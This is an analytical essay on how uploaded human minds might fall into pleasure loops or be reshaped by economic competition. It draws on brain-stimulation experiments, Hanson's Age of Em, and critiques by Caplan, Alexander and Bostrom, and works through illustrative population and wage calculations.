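*When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* describes an experiment on a 35-year-old man, reported in 1963 by a group under the psychiatrist Robert Heath at Tulane University. The man had electrodes in eight brain structures, and a lever and a button that each activated one of them. He pressed steadily to stimulate several of the sites. But when the researchers secretly turned the current off, he kept pressing at the same rate, up to 2,000 times, until they told him to stop. He also left a tray of food untouched after seven hours without eating, though he later said he knew he could have stopped to eat. He may have been pressing partly because he thought the researchers wanted him to.

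Heath's best-known patient is B-19, a 24-year-old man he was trying to cure of depression and of being gay. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports that B-19 stimulated himself about 1,500 times in a three-hour session, or about once every seven seconds, and protested vigorously when it ended.

In 1986, Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a third case, a woman with chronic pain who had an electrode in her thalamus that she could control at home. At her worst she used it all day, neglected her family and her own hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial. Sometimes she begged her family to keep the stimulator from her, but she soon demanded it back.

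These patients were ill or in distress before anyone gave them a switch, so we cannot infer from their cases how most people would behave. But the cases do show that someone can understand what is happening, want it to stop, and still keep using the switch.

### Why pressing a lever does not prove pleasure

Neuroscientists distinguish wanting, the pull towards getting something, from liking, the pleasure of having it. The two usually go together, but someone can keep reaching for salted peanuts long after they have stopped tasting good. Norgren explains that in the 1950s, before this distinction, psychologists treated reinforcement as another word for reward, and took reward to mean pleasure. They therefore assumed that a rat pressing a lever 5,000 times an hour was enjoying itself enormously.

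Lever pressing measures wanting, because the animal has to make an effort to get something. To measure liking, researchers drip sugar solution into a rat's mouth and watch its face, as *Endogenous opioids in the olfactory tubercle and their roles in olfaction* describes. The rat does not have to do anything to get the sugar, and if it likes the taste, it sticks its tongue out rhythmically. Rats without working dopamine neurons still do this, although they will hardly make an effort for food. In people, the drug L-DOPA raises dopamine levels without raising ratings of pleasure, according to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*. The size of the dopamine surge that amphetamine causes is a good guide to how much more of the drug people want, but not to how much they like it.

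Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, use this distinction to explain addiction. They argue that in vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system increasingly responsive to anything associated with the drug. Wanting grows and can persist for years after the last dose, even if the person likes the drug no more than before, or likes it less. Other researchers doubt that this applies to heroin, partly because two brain-scanning studies of dependent users found no dopamine release after an opioid injection. Robinson and Berridge reply that those users had taken methadone the day before, which may have masked the effect, and that such scans detect only large changes. The role of dopamine in opioid addiction is unsettled, but the evidence that wanting and liking can vary separately does not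 depend on it.

Whether B-19 enjoyed his three hours is also uncertain. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth. In the BBC's *The science of addiction*, the psychologist Kent Berridge emphasises B-19's sexual arousal and compulsion to press, and Heath himself noticed, when he asked how the electrode felt, that B-19 did not seem to enjoy it much. *The Neuroscience of Pleasure* concludes that the transcripts of most such cases describe wanting, sometimes with an unpleasant nervousness, and only a few describe real enjoyment.

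An upload that stimulated itself might therefore end up in a loop it did not enjoy. It would neglect its work whether or not it enjoyed the loop, so its enjoyment would have little effect on whether a population of uploads survives. Anyone deciding whether to leave a looping mind alone, however, would have a strong reason to find out whether it was enjoying the loop.

### Three ways into a loop

An upload could switch on its own pleasure most directly by editing its reward signal. Most edits would be very hard to get right, but an upload could find the reward system by trial and error. In one early experiment, Olds put 76 electrodes in roughly random places in the midbrain and forebrain of rats. Stimulation was rewarding at 36 of them and unpleasant at 11. If an uploaded human brain were similar, three random attempts would have about an 85% chance of finding at least one rewarding site.

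Finding pleasure might take much longer. Rats would work for current at those 36 sites, which shows that they wanted it but not that they liked it. *Affective Neuroscience of Pleasure* (2008) attributes the generation of pleasure to small "hotspots" deep in the brain. Older evidence suggests that such places are rare. Norgren mentions a 1936 study in which stimulation made cats purr at only three of more than 400 sites. Purring is an imperfect sign of contentment, and those three sites were in the same area where rats later pressed fastest, so wanting and liking may overlap there. Still, an upload that tinkered at random and stopped at the first change it felt compelled to repeat would probably have found something it wanted, whether or not it liked it.

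In Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994), an uploaded man named Peer uses software to decide what he cares about. Every so often, the software gives him a new ruling passion. At one point he spends years carving table legs in a simulated workshop, completely absorbed and content. Nobody needs the table legs, and he would be just as happy doing anything else the software chose. Peer is fictional, so he proves nothing about real uploads, but he illustrates that a mind in a loop might look busy, and an inspector who checked only for activity would notice nothing wrong.

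An upload could also leave its brain alone and live in a world built to please it. Its friends there would laugh at all its jokes, and its games would always be just hard enough. Every pleasure would come through the senses, and the upload could drift in gradually, spending a little less time each year with real people, who are harder to please. It would still learn, so it could get bored, and the designers would have to keep changing the world to prevent that.

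Replaying one good state would prevent boredom. An operator could save the upload at a moment of great joy, run it for a minute, then restore the saved version and run it again. The upload would not remember earlier repetitions, so each would feel like the first. It could not decide to leave, since it would never get past the first minute, so someone outside would have to stop the program. Replay requires no knowledge of how the brain works, only the ability to save and restore a file, which every upload's operator would have.

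### Whether a mind would want to enter one

A mind with access to a pleasure loop won't necessarily use it. A woman who wants her daughter to be safe would gain nothing, by her own standards, from editing herself to feel that her daughter is safe, but the edit would work if she only wanted to stop worrying. Most people want both the real outcome and the feeling, and they may not know how strong each desire is until they have the choice.

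In *Embracing competitive developments*, the neuroscientist Randal Koene argues that the strongest requirement for a thinking entity in a competitive world is a "survival-oriented self-consistent reward mechanism". Some minds will learn to change what rewards them in order to get more reward. Once its purposes are no longer fixed, such a mind may become nihilistic and then turn passive, kill itself, or lose out to rivals whose rewards are still tied to resources and survival. Koene suspects that human intelligence is so finely balanced that most modifications would endanger it. He still favours uploading, because full access to a mind would let people try small changes and find those that preserve the drive to survive.

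It is hard to dispute that where minds compete, those that want to survive and act on it will tend to outlast those that don't. The claim that having no fixed purpose leads to nihilism is much weaker. Plenty of people have no overall purpose and get up in the morning because they are hungry, curious or expected at work, and a faithful upload would keep those motives unless it edited them away. Koene's remedy also carries the risk he describes, because full access gives a mind what it needs to enter a loop. An upload experimenting on its own reward would struggle to judge the result, since it may be delighted with a change that has ruined it.

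In 2006 the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller made a related conjecture about whole civilisations to explain why astronomers have found no sign of aliens. He argued that animals pursue sweet tastes, attractive faces and the admiration of friends, which used to go with survival and reproduction. Technology eventually supplies these more easily than real food, mates and friends do, creating the same kind of mismatch that has lowered birth rates. Intelligent species would then turn to entertainment and lose interest in having children or exploring space. Miller expected a few lineages to resist, because personality varies and is partly heritable. Their descendants would be hardworking, self-controlled and hostile to virtual pleasures, and would inherit the planet.

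The absence of aliens is poor evidence for this, since intelligent life may be very rare. But the idea that resisters would take over can be tested with arithmetic.

### Whether selection would remove the loopers

A mind in a pleasure loop makes no copies of itself, so it seems that selection should solve the problem, as lineages prone to looping dwindle and others replace them.

Suppose there are 100,000 active minds. In each period, copying increases their number by 5%, and then some of them enter a loop and never come out. The chance of this is 10% for 99,000 ordinary minds and 0.5% for 1,000 resisters, and copies are as susceptible as their originals. The number of ordinary minds is multiplied by 1.05 × 0.90 = 0.945 each period, and the number of resisters by 1.05 × 0.995 = 1.04475. After t periods:

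active minds = 99,000 × 0.945ᵗ + 1,000 × 1.04475ᵗ

| Period | Ordinary minds | Resisters | All active minds | Resisters' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 1% |
| 24 | 25,468 | 2,860 | 28,328 | 10% |
| 48 | 6,552 | 8,177 | 14,729 | 56% |
| 72 | 1,685 | 23,383 | 25,068 | 93% |
| 96 | 434 | 66,863 | 67,297 | 99% |

The active population falls by 85%, to about 14,700, near period 48. Selection then makes it grow again, and it passes its original size in period 106.

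The survivors would also differ from the founders. Some might avoid pleasure loops because they are devoted to their children, others because they despise pleasure or hardly feel any. Selection would favour all of them equally, so the population could recover its numbers but lose much of what its founders cared about.

The rescue depends on having resisters at the start. The rat experiments are not evidence that there would be any, because electrode position explained which rats kept eating. The evidence from drug use is more encouraging, since Robinson and Berridge stress that many people who take addictive drugs never become addicted. But a reward signal that anyone can edit may be much harder to resist than any drug. If every founder had the 10% risk, the active population would shrink by 5.5% a period, and after about 204 periods fewer than one active mind would be left on average. A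 single resister among the 100,000 would have roughly a 90% chance of founding a lasting line, but the active population would fall to about 300 before recovering.

A population can also collapse before its resisters become numerous. Suppose it takes 20,000 active minds to keep the power stations and computer centres running. The number of active minds falls below that in period 33, when there are about 4,200 resisters. The resisters are healthy and multiplying, but they depend on the same machines as everyone else and would stop when the machines did. If there had been 2,000 resisters at the start instead of 1,000, the population would never have fallen below 21,000, and the machines would have kept running.

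Resisters might not stay resistant if loops can spread. A blissful upload could send its settings to friends, or a company could sell them. With 5% copying per period, a group shrinks whenever its members' chance of looping is above about 4.8%. If easy access to other minds' settings raised the resisters' risk from 0.5% to 5%, they would also decline slowly, and eventually nobody would be left to rebuild the population.

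The table leaves out the loopers. By period 48, about 177,000 minds would have entered loops, twelve for every mind still active. Many could still be running, since a looper that owned property could pay for its hardware indefinitely without working or making copies. Bostrom distinguishes agents that competition drives to extinction from agents that survive as an ever smaller share of the population. Loopers with secure property could survive in the second way for a very long time. But their property might not stay secure, because active minds would want the hardware, and a looper would be unlikely to notice a theft, let alone resist it.

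### Letting someone else undo the change

Bostrom suggests a precaution he calls a "safety pact". Before modifying itself, an upload would authorise a trusted agent to reverse the change if the agent thinks the upload would not have approved of the result beforehand. The upload could also give a copy of itself the power to undo the change within a set time.

The decision has to belong to someone else, as the case of the woman with the thalamic electrode shows. She tried to make a pact of this kind with her family, but she kept the right to cancel it and did so whenever the craving returned. An upload could give up that right before making any change.

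Pacts could help even if they sometimes failed. In the invented population, the number of ordinary minds would stop falling if their overseers promptly rescued 53 of every 100 that entered a loop, and ordinary minds would then no longer need resisters to save them.

A pact's main weakness is that it depends on the overseer staying sound. A copy of an ordinary mind has the same 10% risk per period as the original, so after ten periods there is a 65% chance that it is in a loop too. An operator could reduce this risk by switching the copy on only for inspections. But a copy that had been off for a century would judge its original by century-old values, and might undo changes that the original had good reasons to make. An overseer that kept running and changed along with the original would understand those reasons better, but it might also have developed the same problems.

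A pact to reverse modifications also doesn't help an upload that enters a loop without modifying itself. An upload that had spent thirty years withdrawing into a perfectly agreeable world would have made no edits to reverse. Its overseer could restore it from a backup, but that would erase thirty years of its life, and the upload would probably object.

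## Robin Hanson's economy of copied workers

An upload that had to pay for its own hardware could not stay in a pleasure loop for long, because it would run out of money. Robin Hanson began writing about such a world in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which asks what would happen to wages and values if people learned to copy brains before they learned to write software as intelligent as a person. His book *The Age of Em*, which he revised in 2018, answers this question in detail. Competition for work is the main selection pressure in Hanson's scenario, yet he expects the workers to remain recognisably human.

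Hanson compares uploading to moving a program to a new computer, which programmers can do without understanding the program if they understand the language it is written in. Engineers could copy a brain in the same way, without understanding how it thinks. Much of the disagreement about his scenario is about how long engineers would lack that understanding.

### How pay falls to the cost of running

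Hanson gives the example of an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't much care whether there are more people like her. If someone offered to pay for a copy, Hanson thinks she might agree if she expected the copy to find its life worth living, which would depend partly on what it could earn. The copy could also start in debt, borrowing the price of its own computer and repaying the loan from its wages.

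Suppose 1,000 lawyers do this work for $20 an hour each, and running an upload costs $1 an hour. The first copy earns $19 an hour more than it costs, so lenders will want to finance others. Suppose also that clients spend a fixed total of $20,000 an hour on contracts, split equally among the lawyers at work.

| Lawyers at work | Hourly pay | Surplus over running cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $20.00 | $19.00 |
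| 2,000 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| 4,000 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
| 8,000 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 16,000 | $1.25 | $0.25 |
| 20,000 | $1.00 | $0.00 |

Copying stops at 20,000, when another copy would no longer pay for itself. Bill Woolsey, a commenter on Econlib (2016), asked why anyone would want so many uploads, since copying, unlike human reproduction, is not a by-product of something enjoyable. But a large population of lawyers can arise without anyone wanting one, because each lender only has to want the surplus from one more copy.

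Even if 999 lawyers refuse to make copies of themselves and only one agrees, pay still falls to about the lowest wage she will accept. Most of the original lawyers lose their jobs, although there are more lawyers than before, and copies of her make up a large fraction of the profession. Pay could stop falling sooner if no capable upload thought a copy worth making at, say, $3 an hour. Hanson doubts this would last, because any upload willing to accept less would multiply.

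Scarce skills would not earn much more than common ones. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for a job would be the cost of the hardware, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. Two are needed because a sole supplier could hold out for more. If training costs $2 million and each copy works 10,000 hours, training adds $200 an hour to the wage when there is one copy, but only 2 cents when there are 10,000. In a passage that Econlib reprints, Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors, since lawyers would no longer be more expensive.

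A lineage that wants a tenth of its time for leisure pays for every hour its copies run, but they earn in only nine hours out of ten. When pay is $20, they average $18 an hour and can easily afford the leisure. They break even when pay is $1.11. Lineages that work all the time keep copying until pay falls to $1, and the leisure-loving copies then lose 10 cents an hour. When margins are this thin, a small difference in output makes a very large difference in fitness. The leisure-loving copies live on savings until the money runs out, and copies of their rivals take their places.

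It is uncertain how far wages would exceed subsistence. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor asks whether the gap would be 50% or 1%, and thinks Hanson hints at 50%. If subsistence costs $1 an hour, an upload earning $1.50 could spend a third of its time on leisure and still cover its costs, while one earning $1.01 could take about 14 minutes of leisure a day. Even at $1.50, an upload that took this leisure would lose ground to rivals that worked more, because they would have more money left over to buy copies.

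Some rest increases a worker's total output. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's figures that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores it at 1% a minute. Someone who worked for eight hours without stopping would average 76% of full performance. Someone who took six minutes off after each hour would average 88%, even counting the breaks as lost time. So a lineage that spent a tenth of its time on well-timed breaks would outcompete one that never stopped. In 1994, Hanson wrote that competition would eliminate "frills", meaning consumption that does not add enough to long-term productivity.

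Alexander also describes a way to make holidays almost free. One upload takes every day off. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it, which work for 24 hours and are then deleted, provided they accept deletion. At $1 an hour, the day off costs $24, or a tenth of a cent for each of the copies' 24,000 hours of work. Every worker remembers a life of constant holidays. These uploads would enjoy leisure as much as ever, even though it would make up almost none of the hours they live.

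### Why the workers would still be human

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that brains are too complex to reorganise usefully, apart from a limited set of tweaks. Selection would therefore act first through employers' choices about which minds to copy, how to train them and when to retire them.

Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive lineages, whose members would be about as exceptional as today's billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medallists. Choosing 1,000 people out of 8 billion means taking one in eight million. If a trait such as stamina follows a bell curve, everyone chosen for it would be more than five standard deviations above average. Real selection would be weaker, because many people would not volunteer and most jobs need several traits at once. Still, selection could make a population of uploads very different from ours before anyone altered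 any minds. Based on research into traits that correlate with productivity, Hanson guesses that these uploads would tend to be smart, conscientious, agreeable, religious, married and good at getting up in the morning.

Hanson wrote in 1994 that lenders would speed up this selection by seeking out people with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be the most likely to repay. He also thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs if scanning a new person cost far more than copying an existing upload, or if the first uploads ran fast enough to gain a long lead in experience.

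Training would also work by selection, since an employer could train many copies in different ways and then mass-produce the best one. Hanson therefore expects employers to want a lot of variation among trainees but very little among workers.

He also expects minds to lose flexibility with experience, so that after at most a few subjective centuries an upload could no longer compete with younger ones. Most working copies would be near their most productive age, which he puts at 50 or more. People of that age tend to prefer peace to excitement, have stronger attachments and commit fewer crimes. Fifty-year-old uploads would therefore want different things from twenty-year-old ones, even if both were copied from the same scanned people.

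Uploads could retire cheaply by running slowly. In the lawyers' economy, running at a thousandth of human speed would cost $8.76 a year, which 1% interest on $876 would cover. Retirees could keep motives that the labour market no longer rewarded for as long as the society around them stayed stable, though Hanson warns that this might not be long for slow minds.

In his chapter on psychology, Hanson predicts that competition would weaken some inclinations, such as those for art, sex and parenting, before it removed any major human capacity. He expects the most deeply entrenched features to last longest: those that support social life, embody shared standards, or are shared with most other mammals. In 1994 he thought that the desire for children might be the hardest to change. Because children would be a poor investment when adults could be copied, uploads might go on wanting children for a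 long time without having any.

### The numbers and where they come from

Hanson chose some values because he thought them most likely and others because they were simple to work with. He also considered variations, including many more lineages and a later peak age.

| Quantity | Hanson's figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | Within about four times hardware cost | Follows from competition, once 1,000 people have been scanned and 1,000 useful tweaks exist |
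| Dominant lineages | 1,000 | A value for the main scenario |
| Typical speed | 1,000 times human speed | An estimate that depends on signal delays and the size of cities |
| Working day | Perhaps 12 subjective hours | A guess from low wages and selection for hard workers |
| Peak age | 50 or more | Inferred from the ages at which people do their best work |
| Working life | At most a few subjective centuries | An assumption that minds lose flexibility, as other complex systems do |
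| Economic doubling time | One month | Chosen from a range of estimates |
| Length of the era | One or two calendar years | Extrapolated from earlier eras |

Hanson's most important assumption is that artificial intelligence will be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrive, which leaves plenty of work for copied people. Alexander doubted this in 2016, and since then artificial intelligence has advanced much faster than brain emulation. That progress makes the scenario less likely, but it does not affect the reasoning about wages if the scenario occurred. Hanson expected his analysis to be useful in at least 30% of the futures that meet his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures.

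### Could an economy double every month?

Hanson gives two arguments that an economy of copied workers could double every month, 180 times as fast as today's economy, which doubles about every fifteen years. The first is that machines can already make machines quickly. One 3D printer produced about half its own parts in three days. If the rest took ten times as long, the printer could copy itself in about five weeks. Once factories could make workers as fast as equipment, a shortage of labour would no longer hold growth back. The second argument is that growth rates jumped with the arrival of farming and again with industry, and a third jump of similar proportions would give a doubling time of between a week and a month.

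Bryan Caplan, Hanson's colleague at George Mason University, called this the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, from zoning laws to natural resources to any essential task that uploads do badly and humans must do at human speed. Hanson replied that the same argument would have ruled out the two earlier jumps, and that a city or nation that removed the obstacles might quickly dominate the world. Caplan answered that an economy doubling every month has to overcome bottlenecks at an ever faster rate. Even if uploads existed, he thought one in a million was a generous probability for monthly doubling. In another post on Econlib (2016), he predicted that the world economy would never double even in a year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, asked in the comments which bottleneck no amount of technology could double within a year.

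Caplan is right that a printer that can copy itself is far from an economy that can do so, and that two past jumps in growth are a small sample for predicting a third. But the growth rate has little effect on selection among uploads. If bottlenecks held the supply of computers to 4,000, the lawyers would earn $5 an hour, and competition for computers would raise the rent until running a copy also cost $5 an hour. The lineage that wanted a tenth of its time for leisure would average $4.50 an hour and still go broke. Caplan accepts the wage argument. In an earlier Econlib post, he reported "near-complete agreement" with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only their subsistence.

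### Alexander on editing away everything but work

Alexander's main worry is that Hanson doesn't take his predictions far enough. Hanson writes that uploads might use tweaks to suppress their sexuality, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. Alexander points out that a high enough dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and he expects uploads to adopt the tweak almost immediately, followed by stimulants. The main drawbacks of drugs such as Adderall are addiction and harm to health, but an upload has no body to harm, an operator could confine the effect to a few brain regions, and a backup could replace any mind that the treatment ruined.

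Employers might also take control of their workers' reward systems, so that workers wanted to think only about their task. Selection would favour this kind of pleasure loop, because a mind whose employer rewards it only for working would be a formidable competitor, unlike one that rewards itself for nothing. Alexander thinks such workers would be "effectively inhuman" and would no longer fall in love.

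In part of his reply, *Alexander on Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, Hanson finds it odd to see no value in lives absorbed in work, and notes that people admire workaholics. He says Alexander, who has a demanding job and writes long essays in his spare time, is the sort of person an upload economy would copy. But Alexander is worried about workers who have lost the ability to care about anything else, and that doesn't describe a busy psychiatrist who writes essays because he likes to.

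The rest of Hanson's reply, about what makes people productive, is stronger. Workers who take breaks get more done. A wandering mind notices problems and opportunities outside the current task. People who attend only to their tasks often lose out to those who build relationships, which love and sex help sustain. Hanson argues that these parts of the mind evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repurpose them than to throw them out. He says this only of the early part of the era and offers no long-term assurances.

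Paxil shows that a crude tweak can dull a desire, but not that anyone works better without it. Uploads would make that easy to test. If the output of individual copies varies by about 10%, a trial needs roughly 1,600 copies in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting a 1% improvement. At a thousand times human speed, a trial lasting 100 working hours would take six minutes, and at $1 an hour per copy it would cost about $320,000. A trial lasting ten subjective years would cost far more but take less than four days.

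The rewards would easily justify the expense. A commenter on Hanson's reply noted that a company would always prefer an upload that did the same work with 10% less processing power. In the lawyers' economy, such an upload would cost 90 cents an hour to run, and once pay fell to 90 cents, every unmodified copy would lose money. Hanson's expectation therefore depends on useful tweaks being rare. Ignorance of how the brain works would not be enough to protect human motives, because this kind of testing requires little understanding.

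### Can self-awareness be removed?

Tom West, commenting on Caplan's review at Econlib, wanted to go further than Alexander. He found it almost ridiculous that people could emulate a whole brain yet not know how to suppress its self-awareness. If they removed the self-awareness and kept the intellect, he suggested, nobody would need to motivate uploads or fear them. Hanson replied that no one knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed while the rest kept working. West agreed, but said that anyone able to emulate brains would have learned vastly more about them and would have an endless supply of minds to experiment on.

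West's first point does not follow from Hanson's premise that engineers can copy a brain they don't understand. His point about experiments is better, for the same reason that Alexander's is. But the two men may mean different things by self-awareness. If it means keeping track of what she knows, what she has promised and where she tends to make mistakes, a lawyer needs it to do her job well, so competition should preserve it. If it means having experiences at all, an employer who looked only at her contracts could not tell whether an edit had removed it.

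### Caplan on copying the docile

Caplan thinks the uploads could lose most of their personality without any editing. He asked in his review why employers wouldn't mostly copy "robot-like" people, meaning humble workaholics who have little personal life and serve without complaint. Hanson's analogies between uploads and ordinary people would be weaker if the uploads came from such an unusual minority.

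Caplan (2016) set out his reasoning in five steps. Most people would not regard uploads as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would decide which brains to copy and could enslave the copies. The only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that owners don't know how much each one can do, and so waste punishments on people who are already doing their best. Copying would solve this, since an owner could make a few dozen copies, threaten them with death, and see what they achieved. Owners who had bred uploads for docility would also have little reason to fear a rebellion. In *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, Caplan adds that docile slaves are more profitable because owners spend nothing on forcing them to obey. He also doubts that uploads would be conscious, in which case none of this would hurt anyone.

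Hanson answers that employers would look for the most productive people, and that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. In Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he says he consulted dozens of articles on productivity and found no claim that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. Threats of pain seem to help only with routine physical labour. Caplan replies that those studies cover workers who are free to quit. His counterexample is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not leave, feared execution, and built a bomb quickly.

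This is one case, and it fits badly with the rest of Caplan's argument. The scientists did complex work under threat because they wanted to live. Threats would not motivate a worker who cares only about serving, so an employer who relied on them would have to copy people who care about something else, such as staying alive.

Slavery would also become less profitable as wages fell. If hardware costs $1 an hour, the owner of an unpaid copy working as a lawyer keeps $19 an hour when lawyers earn $20, but nothing when they earn $1. The temptation to enslave copies would be greatest at the start, but Hanson points out in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status* that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first uploads would therefore be people who expected good treatment, unless someone killed people to scan them. Volunteers could still be wrong about how they would be treated, and a thief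 who stole a copy could ignore whatever the original had agreed to.

The speed of uploads also makes them hard for Caplan's owners to supervise. Peter McCluskey, a commenter on Caplan's post, noted that an owner who checked on uploads once a day would see them only every three or four years of their lives, about as often as the owners of sailing ships heard from crews on the longest voyages. Closer supervision would fall to other uploads, and McCluskey expects them to sympathise with their workers for the same reasons that human managers do.

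Hanson challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, and the results give a rough idea of how much depends on docility. Caplan judged the claims on those pages to be about 80% wrong. Hanson excluded a few that he thought Caplan had misread or could not judge, and counted 12 disagreements out of 19, or 63%. Half of those came from Caplan's belief that uploads would be like robots, and without it the figure would have been about 31%. The sample is very small, and both men were judging their own dispute. Even if Caplan is right about whom employers would copy, docile people get lonely and fall in love, so a population descended from them would still have many human motives, though it might rarely act on them against an employer's wishes.

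### How long human motives would last

If uploaded minds can be edited only crudely, competition in Hanson's economy should preserve the motives that help people work together, including loyalty to a team, pride in good work, curiosity about problems and a desire for colleagues' respect. Love has a good chance of surviving too, since Hanson expects demand for lasting partnerships to persist even if sex becomes optional. Workers would rarely get more leisure than they need to recover, and they would probably feel less drawn to art and parenthood.

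The era would be short by the calendar, but workers running at a thousand times human speed would experience two calendar years as 2,000 years, enough for forty successive fifty-year careers. In 1994 Hanson wrote that the era would end when people understood the brain well enough to modify it substantially, merge copies or split off parts of minds, and that anything beyond that point was hard to predict. His scenario therefore gives no reason to expect human motives to survive once people can skillfully edit minds.

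The uploads might develop that editing themselves. Some would be neuroscientists, working at a thousand times human speed on minds they could copy, alter and restore. If they needed a century of subjective time to learn how to redesign a brain, they would finish in about five weeks of calendar time.

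## Nick Bostrom's two futures: outsourced minds and joyless work

Bostrom's 2004 paper begins where Hanson stops forecasting, at the point where people can take minds apart and rebuild them. It describes two ways competition among uploads might remove what makes their lives worth living. In one, uploads outsource their mental functions until no conscious person is left. In the other, they stay conscious but do nothing except work.

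Bostrom presents both futures as possibilities, not predictions, in arguing against what he calls the Panglossian view, which holds that evolution has gone well so far and so will probably continue to. He objects first that we would see a record of success even if success were extremely rare. Suppose that on 99.9% of the planets where life starts, it dies out before anyone evolves who could wonder about it. All the creatures who do wonder will live on the remaining planets and look back on unbroken progress. His other objection is that even a real trend can end. Life could keep growing more complex and intelligent while everything we value about it disappeared, without any war or plague. He says we have no strong reason to think either that evolution will take this course by default or that it won't.

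Possibility is enough to make that point. To judge how much to worry, we also need to know what would have to be true for each future to happen.

### Minds that outsource their thinking

In the first future, an upload with accounts to do might start by buying time on a company's module that does arithmetic more cheaply than the upload can. Later it hires a language module to put its thoughts into words, and eventually an executive module that reads its goals and runs its life. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and therefore earn more, so suppliers adopt standards, and some modules specialise in translating between them. Bostrom compares uploads that insist on doing everything themselves to people who knit their own cardigans. These uploads may enjoy the work, but they are less efficient than their competitors and gradually lose out.

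This would leave an economy of modules and combinations of modules. Some might be simpler than a human mind, some might be vast colonies, and some might be about as complex as a person but organised quite differently. Corporations and states are also complex, but we don't usually think they feel anything beyond what the people in them feel, and we close them down without regret when they serve nobody. A world containing only such things could be rich and technically brilliant, but Bostrom says it would in a sense be uninhabited. He would not mind machines replacing biological humans, since he sees no basic moral difference between neurons and silicon, as long as some of the machines were conscious.

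For this to happen, neuroscientists would have to divide a mind into parts that still work when separated and that fit other people's minds. Bostrom concedes that the parts might not fit. A mathematics module might have to match a particular language module, and both might have to match the executive module, in which case the most efficient package could be about the size of a whole human mind. But he sees no good reason to count on this. Human minds may be the best design only for brains that cannot copy parts from one another or exchange signals at high speed. Without those limits, there might be "no niche for mental architectures of a human kind".

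Outsourcing also takes effort. A firm that hires an outside accountant has to explain its business to him and check his work, and in 1937 the economist Ronald Coase used costs of this sort to explain why firms exist. Bostrom mentions this literature in a note but does not apply it to uploads. It suggests that an upload would keep doing for itself any task that takes longer to explain than to do, and such tasks may make up a large part of what a mind does.

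Finally, consciousness would have to disappear along with the whole person, and nobody knows whether it would. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) considers it an open question whether every intelligent agent that can model itself and the world is conscious. If every such agent is, an executive module that managed someone's life would probably be conscious too. The economy would then have conscious inhabitants, though perhaps few and very strange.

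### Work and nothing else

The second future needs much less technology, because nobody has to take a mind apart. It could happen if uploads can copy themselves freely, pay falls close to subsistence, and time spent on jokes, love, games, art or friendship adds less to an upload's output than work does. Bostrom imagines endless repetitive labour "aimed at improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". The workers would be conscious, but their world would have lost most of what gives life value.

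Hanson expects uploaded workers to keep love and curiosity because these make people more productive. That may be true of the jobs and minds we know, but Bostrom asks why we should be confident that it will stay true, since people evolved these motivations in environments where they helped people leave descendants.

Showing off might preserve some human pastimes. Biologists explain the peacock's tail as a signal that is hard to fake, since only a healthy bird can grow one. Poems, parties and jokes may similarly show a person's intelligence, wealth or good allies. Uploads would still want others to choose them as employees and partners, so the wittiest might continue to prosper even if wit didn't help them do their work.

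Bostrom has three doubts about this. First, many displays in nature exist to attract mates, but uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, uploads might have easier ways to prove their qualities, such as letting an auditor inspect their minds, much as lenders today check applicants' bank statements rather than their watches. Third, future displays might be beautiful, but they might also use a lot of resources without being worth anything. At ceremonies called potlatches, for example, Kwakiutl chiefs in the Pacific Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

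The doubt about auditors seems the most serious. An employer could find out whether an upload was clever by running a copy for a day and looking at its work, without needing to hear it tell jokes. Humour might last longer as a way to find out whether two uploads get on, which is harder to judge from either one's file.

### Two ways to lose

Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they remain conscious and still do some things for their own sake. They could lose the competition by running out of resources and dying out. Or, like loopers with secure property, they could keep everything they own but shrink to a tiny share of the population as other agents multiplied.

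In the second case, nobody who loved music would have to give it up. Bostrom still considers this outcome a disaster, because the other agents would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. How bad it seems depends on whether it is compared with the present or with what could have been. A billion happy uploads surrounded by trillions of unconscious workers might be no worse off than a billion happy people today, but they would occupy very little of a universe that could have been full of lives like theirs.

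He also doubts that the happy minority would be safe. More productive agents could take its property by force or persuade governments to change the laws in their favour. Even a general war might not destroy the minority, since it would probably not simply set those who enjoy life against those who only work. If agents could commit permanently to an alliance and prove that they had, some eudaemonic agents might negotiate a secure place on the winning side.

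### Would efficient work be enjoyable?

Constant work might not be so terrible if the workers loved it. In *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that surpass human intelligence, Bostrom asks whether they would. In the extract *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?* (Bostrom, 2014), he warns us not to answer by imagining how we would feel in their place. Surveys find that most people are fairly happy, with an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, but this is poor evidence about uploads, because someone could adjust an upload's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. In a competitive economy without regulation, the owners of capital would choose whatever mood got the most work done.

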